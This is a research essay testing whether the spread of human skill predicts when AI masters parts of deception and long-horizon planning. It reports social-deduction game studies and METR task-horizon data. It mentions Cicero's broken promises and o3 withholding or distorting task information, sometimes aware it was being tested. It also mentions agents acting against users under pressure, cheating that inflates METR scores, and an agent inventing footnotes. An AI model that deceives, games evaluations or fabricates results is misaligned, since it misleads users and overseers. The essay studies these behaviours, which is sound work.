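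Even the larger figure may overstate lasting differences between speakers. All the judges heard the same eight answers from each speaker, so a speaker may have seemed hard to read only because they drew easy questions. If the ease of judging one person's answers varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging over eight answers would still leave a standard deviation of about 7 points between equally skilled people.

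Judges' accuracy is also the wrong measure of how well someone lies. If judges believed everything a speaker said, their accuracy would be 50 percent, since they would get every truth right and every lie wrong. A better measure is how often people believe the speaker. In the same data, judges believed the average speaker 63 percent of the time, again with a standard deviation of 8 points. They would believe a speaker at the 99th percentile about 81 percent of the time, which is 2.5 times the median speaker's odds of being believed. This spread is moderate and close to the one for programming in the earlier comparison.

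Much of this spread may have nothing to do with skill at lying. Bond and DePaulo found that some people seem more credible than others whether they are lying or telling the truth. A relaxed person with a steady voice can lie successfully without planning anything, while a nervous person looks guilty even when innocent. Practice also matters, and the spread heuristic requires that people have had equal amounts of it. People who find lying more acceptable tend to be better at it, perhaps because they lie more often.

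This makes the human figure a poor guide to AI that communicates in writing. Text removes the face, the voice and the hesitation, which account for much of the difference in how credible people seem. People could vary far less in how well they lie in writing, but none of these experiments measured that. For AI that speaks, a developer can choose a calm voice, which would give the system an advantage few people have without making it any better at inventing lies.

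Pfründer and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people and AI. They gave people and Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, written accounts of personal experiences, some real and some invented. Each writer had to reword a true account so that it looked false, or a false one so that it looked true, without changing its meaning. A program that classified 78 percent of such accounts correctly then labeled each attempt as true or false. The writer saw the label and could try again, up to ten times. The results cover 223 people and 278 attempts by Llama.

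| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look false | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama's odds of passing off a lie as the truth were nearly nine times people's, and it needed fewer attempts to get its best result. But it failed at the reverse task of making the truth look like a lie, which suggests that its writing tends to read as true whatever the task, rather than that it is skilled at deception. The program classified more than 90 percent of Llama's rewritten accounts as true, regardless of Llama's instructions. Pfründer and colleagues' analysis of the wording supports this explanation. People made targeted use of the signs of lying, while Llama made general changes that signal truth.

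That advantage could still help someone who wants to deceive, but the experiment did not test most of what a liar does, such as inventing a story, answering questions about it and remembering it a week later. It also tested whether Llama could fool a program, which may judge the honesty of writing differently from a person. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence about human readers, since their participants barely noticed inaccurate claims.

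### Bluffing

A poker player bets on cards that opponents can't see, so a player with a weak hand can bet heavily and hope that everyone else gives up. How often to do this is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. An opponent who calls the bet risks $100 to win $200. If a share q of these bets are bluffs, then:

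opponent's average gain from calling = 200q − 100(1 − q)

The gain is zero when q is one third. If a player bluffs that often, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding.

A program can find such frequencies by playing against itself millions of times, without human examples or any understanding of people. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, learned this way. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker, in which players choose the size of their bets. Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

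These victories fit the heuristic if poker skill varies widely, and whether it does depends on how long people play. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) used Elo ratings to compare games and found that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if a coin flip decided three out of every four games. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, an account of the same research, adds that skill outweighs luck in poker after roughly a hundred games.

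Poker ratings reflect more than skill at bluffing, since good players also calculate odds and manage their money better. A poker bluff also isn't quite strategic deception, because an opponent who knows the right bluffing rate is uncertain about the cards but doesn't believe anything false.

The board game Diplomacy is closer to ordinary lying. Seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so anyone can promise help and attack instead. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Meta had trained it to be largely honest, though Park and colleagues later documented promises it broke. Cicero's results are good evidence of skill at tactics and negotiation, but much weaker evidence of skill at lying.

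### Hiding a role or a secret

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves, a team hostile to the rest. Everyone debates and votes on whom to eliminate, and the werewolves survive by seeming innocent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which a system built on GPT-4 played alongside people and, in the werewolf role, won as many games as they did. But players spoke in turn, without the interruptions and quick replies of a normal game, which may have favoured the AI.

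In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran 35 games of Mafia among GPT-4o players, who could choose when to speak, and compared them with 28 games that people had played online. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts and guessed which two players were mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52.3 percent of readings of AI games and 58.6 percent of readings of human games. Random guesses would have succeeded about 38 percent of the time for AI games and 40 percent for human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players were better deceivers than the human players.

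Their data don't support so firm a conclusion. The gap is about 6 percentage points, and its standard error is about 7 even if every reading is treated as independent. The readings aren't independent, because the detector read the same games again after each day of play. The result reversed on the fourth day, when the detector succeeded in 78 percent of AI games and 62.5 percent of human ones, although only 17 games lasted that long. The transcripts also averaged about 29,500 words for AI games and about 430 for human games, so the detector had two very different reading tasks.

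Games that mix people and AI are a better test because both then face the same opponents. Few such studies exist, and they are small. *Time to Talk* (2025) placed one AI player among people in 21 games of Mafia. With two mafia members among about eight players, assigning roles at random would make the AI a mafia member in only about five of them. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) put people and AI together in a similar game, Avalon, but gave the AI only honest roles. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used only AI players and recommends mixed groups for future work.

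Another approach compares AI models' choices with those of human players. *Beyond Survival* (2025) turned televised games of Werewolf into multiple-choice questions, some of them about deception. This measures agreement with human strategy, so a model that chose a better lie than the human player's would lose marks.

Tests among AI models can at least show which parts of concealment are difficult for them. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games whose rules decide the winner. In two of the games, Chameleon and Spyfall, most players share a secret that is hidden from one opponent. Half of the models gave the secret away. In Chameleon, the stronger models kept the secret word out of their clues but often revealed it in the later discussion. How well a model kept secrets correlated at 0.85 or more with its score on a test of tracking what other people know, but at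 no more than about 0.5 with its scores on tests of general knowledge.

He and colleagues also rated each model separately as a deceiver and as a detector. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini was rated 26 points above the small model Qwen2.5-3B as a spy and 693 points above it as a spy-catcher. Those gaps imply that, against the same opponents, GPT-5-mini's odds of winning are 1.2 times Qwen2.5-3B's as a spy and 54 times as a spy-catcher. People show the opposite pattern in Bond and DePaulo's data, differing more as liars than as lie detectors. The model comparison covers only one pair in one game, and players in Resistance can learn from failed missions as well as from what other players say. Still, AI models may differ widely in a skill even if people differ little in it.

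The strongest model in SocialGym was GPT-5-mini, well behind the best models of late 2026, so models may already leak secrets less often. Developers can also improve them cheaply by training on these games, because every attempt can be scored automatically from the rules. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on Werewolf and similar games, then tests them on games left out of the training, including Spyfall. If skill at hiding a role carries over from one game to another, the verifiability argument predicts fast progress.

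### Ability and inclination

In all of these games, the players are told to deceive. Kao and colleagues even count everything a mafia member says as a lie. In WOLF, the AI werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 percent of their turns. We can't infer from that rate how often the same models would lie to a customer, since a model may be able to deceive but seldom do so.

The difference between how often a model tries to deceive and how often it succeeds matters because harm depends on both. Suppose one model tries in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while another tries in 100 of every 1,000 and succeeds 20 percent of the time. Over 1,000 conversations, the less skilled model deceives an average of 20 people and the more skilled one fewer than one.

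The spread heuristic concerns only how often attempts at deception succeed. Human differences in skill might help predict when AI will be able to lie well, but how often it lies depends on what its developers train it to do, what users ask for and what it gains by lying. None of these is related to how much people differ in skill.

Laboratory evaluations have found that AI models can deceive and, in some circumstances, are inclined to. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies in simple scenarios where an older GPT-3 model failed. Kao and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents under extreme pressure acted against their users' wishes. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested how often OpenAI's o3 model withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. Training aimed at this behaviour cut the rate from 13 percent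 to 0.4 percent. The model sometimes recognized that it was being tested, which may account for part of the drop.

A thirtyfold change of this kind can happen within weeks, with no matching change in what the model can do. Forecasts of ability therefore can't replace measurements of behaviour, or vice versa. We can't infer that a model lies badly because it rarely lies in tests, or that it lies often because it has a high win rate at Werewolf.

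### Predicted and observed order

The heuristic predicts that AI should master the parts of deception in order of spread, starting with the widest.

| Part | Spread among people | Predicted | Observed | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing at poker | Wide over many hands | First | Passed ordinary players by about 1997 and no-limit professionals in 2017 | How much players differ in bluffing alone |
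| Being believed | Moderate, mostly in person | Second | Beat people at making written lies look true in 2026, with a program as judge | Human readers, and the spread among writers |
| Detecting lies | Very narrow | Last | Trained programs ahead by 2009; general-purpose models level in 2026 | People and leading models on the same verified statements, after equal practice |
| Hiding a role or secret | Unknown | No prediction | Level with people at Werewolf by 2024 | Large mixed games, with enough rounds to rate each person |

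If only general-purpose models count as lie detectors, the three parts of deception with a known spread in human skill emerged in AI in the predicted order. This is weak support, because three items would fall into that order by chance one time in six. Ease of verification also predicts this order. The rules of poker determine the result of a hand immediately, and a listener's reaction can show whether a lie worked, but checking a lie detector's answers requires someone who knows the truth.

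If trained programs count, lie detection moves from last place to second. Lie detection has the narrowest spread, and adding it to the ten earlier tasks, dated to 2009, lowers the rank correlation between spread and the dates when AI passed ordinary people from 0.83 to 0.62. Treating it instead as a skill at which AI has not yet passed people raises the correlation to 0.87. The trained programs differ from the general-purpose models mainly in having practised on labelled lies. The general-purpose models, like the people in Bond and DePaulo's review, had to judge without that practice.

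## Applying the test to long-horizon planning

Large projects may take years to succeed or fail, so psychologists can run very few trials on them, compared with thousands on lying, where an attempt can succeed within a sentence. As a result, nobody has a single figure for how much people differ in long-horizon planning. Its parts are easier to study: looking ahead and comparing possible moves, splitting a large goal into steps, tracking progress, and recovering when something goes wrong.

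### How much people differ in each part

Psychologists have studied planning in chess since the 1940s without agreeing on whether strong players look further ahead than weaker ones. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a simpler game, in which two players compete to line up four pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They estimated how far ahead people looked by fitting a computer model of search to their moves. More expert players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in data from people playing on their phones.

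Players become expert mainly by practising, so practice, which the spread heuristic excludes, probably explains some of this difference in depth. Chess ratings have the same problem, and they also reflect how well players recognize familiar positions, which isn't planning.

Standard tests of splitting a goal into steps are too easy to show how much healthy adults differ. In the Tower of London, a person rearranges three coloured balls on three pegs in as few moves as possible. The balls have only 36 possible arrangements, so many healthy adults score near the top. Van Opheusden and colleagues make this criticism of planning tests in general, arguing that simple tasks limit how deeply anyone can plan.

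The Tower of Hanoi has no such ceiling. The player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 63 for six disks. But a simple rule solves every version: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. People who know the rule can solve puzzles that people who don't know it can't, so differences in scores partly reflect who has learned the rule.

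The best-known evidence on tracking progress comes from brain injuries. In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with damage to the front of the brain who did well on many standard tests but badly when given a list of errands to run. This suggests that keeping track of several tasks is a separate ability, but three patients can't show how much healthy people differ in it. Healthy people are often poor at it too. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 55.

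Recovering from errors has no accepted test at all, though it may matter most in a long project. Suppose a person makes a mistake at each step with probability e and repairs a share r of those mistakes. Their chance of completing n steps is then:

chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))^n

If two people both make mistakes in 5 percent of steps, but one repairs 80 percent of those mistakes and the other 90 percent, the first will complete a 100-step project 37 percent of the time and the second 61 percent. At 1,000 steps, the second person is about 150 times as likely to succeed. A modest difference in one part of planning can therefore produce a very large difference in how often people complete long projects.

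### Programmers and managers

Many claims about exceptional programmers go back to a 1968 experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, in which the slowest of 12 programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. That ratio compares the best with the worst instead of the median, and the 12 did not all use the same programming language.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has collected better data by paying professionals to do software tasks and timing them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that METR's results would change by a factor of 2.3 if these times were off by as much as the spread between people. If that 2.3-fold spread is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, a programmer at the 99th percentile is about seven times as fast as the median one.

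Some of that must be luck or familiarity with a particular tool. If these account for half of the variance, the gap falls to about four times. Hunter and colleagues' figures for complex jobs imply a gap of only about 2.1 times, probably in part because they cover longer periods, over which lucky and unlucky tasks average out.

Managers run longer projects than programmers, but their skill is much harder to measure. Suppose a company's yearly profit margin varies with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to its chief executive, and differences in skill between chief executives shift the margin with a standard deviation of 2 points. Skill would account for only 17 percent of the variance in chief executives' average results after five years, and for half after 25 years. The management researcher Markus Fitza similarly argued in 2014 that much of the apparent effect of chief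 executives on company performance is hard to distinguish from chance.

People plausibly differ greatly in how well they manage long projects, but the only evidence that quantifies the difference comes from programmers working on tasks that last hours rather than months.

### The prediction and the record

If people do differ greatly in how well they manage long projects, the heuristic predicts that AI will master such work early. AI became capable of different kinds of planning decades apart. Deep Blue searched ahead well enough to beat the world chess champion in 1997, but AI could not reliably finish an afternoon of ordinary programming work until the mid-2020s.

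AI also had the other parts of planning in the 1990s. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe during a test. The program turned goals into timed steps, tracked their progress and recovered from simulated faults. It could do this only because engineers had written out a model of the spacecraft and of what each action would do. In a chess program, the rules of the game serve the same purpose. Someone running an unfamiliar software project has no such model and has to discover what each action does along the way.

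### How METR turns task length into a score

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how well AI handles long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with this procedure:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. They used 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took about a second, and the longest about 30 hours. One of the easiest asks which of four files is a shell script, and one of the hardest is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.
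2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and define each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.
3. Have each AI system attempt each task about eight times, with a computer scoring the results.
4. Fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to task length.

With t for the length of the task, the curve is:

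chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50 percent horizon, h, of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. If the ratio for o3 is five, its 80 percent horizon is 22 minutes and β is about 0.86. The curve then gives o3 a chance of 1/(1 + (480/110)^0.86), or about 22 percent, of completing an eight-hour task. It puts o3's 99 percent horizon at roughly half a minute, although METR has too few tasks to measure reliability that high.

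The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can keep working. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone made tasks difficult, it should have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. Other features of a task, such as the knowledge it needs, must matter as well.

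### From two seconds to most of a day

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days between then and early 2025. Growth then seems to have sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contain few very long tasks and researchers often had to guess how long those take people.

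By mid-2026, a model's score could depend more on the scoring rules than on the model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

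Within software, AI mastered the shortest tasks first and the longest last. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded in 95 percent of attempts at tasks of under a minute, but in only 51 percent of attempts at the longer ones. AI therefore started with work that nearly everyone can do and moved on to work where people's results vary most, the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. Some of the human failures had little to do with skill, because the pay encouraged people to give up early on tasks that were going badly. But the repair formula also implies that results should vary more on longer projects.

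A defender of the heuristic could answer that it applies to the skill used at each step, not to the results of the whole project. That would remove the contradiction, but the heuristic could then no longer produce a forecast, because nobody has measured how much people differ in skill at each step.

### Whose hours count

A time horizon depends on how fast the people in the comparison work. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and regular maintainers took to fix the same problems in METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed minor changes before METR could use it.

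The AI systems performed as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times held elsewhere, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, measuring it in maintainers' time instead of contractors' time would put the date on which AI reaches any given horizon 1.3 to 2.4 years later.

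Contractors and maintainers are both skilled, and the main difference between them is that maintainers know the code. That advantage can be larger than the sevenfold gap between the fastest and the typical contractor. Some people who seem exceptionally good at running long projects may simply have been there longest, and the heuristic excludes differences that come from familiarity with a project.

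The growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, that could change the doubling time too, but this possible bias remains untested.

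Applying the same method to people gives a possible date for when AI passed them. The contractors' 50 percent horizon was about 1.5 hours, which o3 had passed by April 2025. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low and should be around eight hours, because the contractors had up to eight hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026, although its confidence interval extends below it. These estimates suggest that AI overtook hired professionals at self-contained, day-long software tasks between those two dates.

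### Where length matters less

AI's success rate does not always fall sharply as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues at MIT had workers judge language models on thousands of job tasks, and found a nearly flat relation between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds.

The two findings can both be right because a task can take a long time without requiring a long plan. A person may need four hours to write a routine report because writing is slow, even if the paragraphs depend little on one another. METR tries to leave such work out. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system, however, is a long task because each fix reveals a new problem.

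Poor measurement could also flatten the MIT curve. If error accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of the recorded lengths, the measured slope will be about half as steep as the true one.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a steady relation between task length and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A likely reason is that people doing short tasks spend much of their time on things other than solving them. In recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between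 a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### What happens inside an AI company

Tests like METR's use self-contained tasks, so data from actual work are a useful check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often AI agents complete research tasks that the company's staff give them. The first two rows below show the share completed without anyone stepping in, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

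| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the implied 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Agents became far more likely to finish a long task without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Each curve rests on only two points, so the 80 percent figures are rough, but they are close to OpenAI's estimate, which can be worked out from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam extrapolates from METR's results and other benchmarks to an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

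Naam concludes that the well-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The gap is real, but AI ability may not explain all of it. Some of OpenAI's tasks may be impossible as described, and if more than one in five is, no agent can reach 80 percent at any task length. The staff also changed which tasks they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement could come from choosing tasks better.

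The type of work made a large difference. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, an elevenfold difference in the odds of success. On October's curve, a task would have to become about 40 times as long for the odds to fall that much. Length could explain some of the difference if the coding tasks were longer, but they were probably not 40 times as long.

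### Records and feedback as the explanation

Long projects leave few records, whatever skill they require. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year completes 12,000 ten-minute tasks or 12 month-long ones. The surviving records usually show the result but not the abandoned plans and changes of direction that led to it.

Feedback is scarce for the same reason. In reinforcement learning, a ten-minute attempt and a day-long one may each produce a single score, but the longer attempt contains many more decisions that could have caused that score. If the model always fails, its attempts are no use for training, so developers may have to train it on shorter tasks first. This would explain why AI mastered METR's tasks roughly in order of length even though a computer could score all of them.

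The new tasks in METR's November update help to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of task length. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task is short, but no computer can check the answer. By then, AI could do many day-long programming tasks that a computer can check. In these cases, lack of feedback limited AI more than task length did.

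Designing a new test for AI has both problems, since it takes judgment and the test's value is slow to become clear. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5, one of the latest models, "borderline above the bar" at this work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Two results fit the feedback explanation less well. OpenAI's agents did poorly on code that runs models for users, even though such code can be tested automatically and timed. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as scarce resources and changing surroundings. AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them just as fast. The feedback explanation would suggest slower progress on those tasks, but this result is weak evidence against it because even the messy tasks had automatic scoring.

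Some failures on long tasks have little to do with planning. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes trying to get agents to copy an article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes its author about two hours. Claude opened a menu and reported that no menu had appeared. ChatGPT's browser copied the main text but invented the footnotes. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen, which would shorten a five-hour horizon to 3 to 8 minutes.

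This failure fits the spread heuristic, because most office workers can copy an article about equally well and seeing is an ancient skill. But recordings of people using screens are also much rarer than text, so a heuristic based on data abundance would predict the same failure.

### A verdict on each part

Look-ahead search fits the heuristic because players differ enormously in games that reward it, and AI mastered those games early. But games also give programs instant feedback, so they aren't evidence that variation in human skill matters more than feedback. Showing that would require a kind of look-ahead in which people differ widely but practice takes a lot of time or resources.

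The heuristic makes no usable prediction about splitting goals into steps, because the standard tests cap scores or reward a known trick. AI could plan this way decades ago when people supplied a model of the world, but it has only recently begun to do so from a loose description. The Rundown AI reports an Anthropic estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

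There is also no sound measure of how much people vary in their ability to track progress, and AI has been slower to improve at this skill. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 model had given up or submitted its work too soon in half of the 32 failures they examined. A version of GPT-4 from a year earlier had done so in 8 of 31 failures. More recently, agents at OpenAI still needed people to keep them on course. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

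AI has improved quickly at recovering from errors. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while the newer o1 did so in only 2 of 32. The comparison is rough, because o1 failed at harder tasks. Without a measure of this skill in humans, the improvement is not evidence for or against the heuristic.

Evidence from whole projects suggests that human skill variation does not predict when AI gains planning abilities, but this evidence is weak where the measurements are best. In the ten-task comparison, the rank correlation between skill spread and the dates when AI passed experts was 0.71. Adding day-long software tasks, with February 2026 as the date AI passed experts, changes the correlation to 0.67 if the best programmers are seven times as fast as the median, or 0.72 if they produce 2.1 times as much.

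Including open-ended management would lower the correlation more, to 0.55, if management has the widest spread in human skill outside games and AI has still not passed expert managers. Both conditions are guesses, and Erdil's forecast for management remains hard to score.
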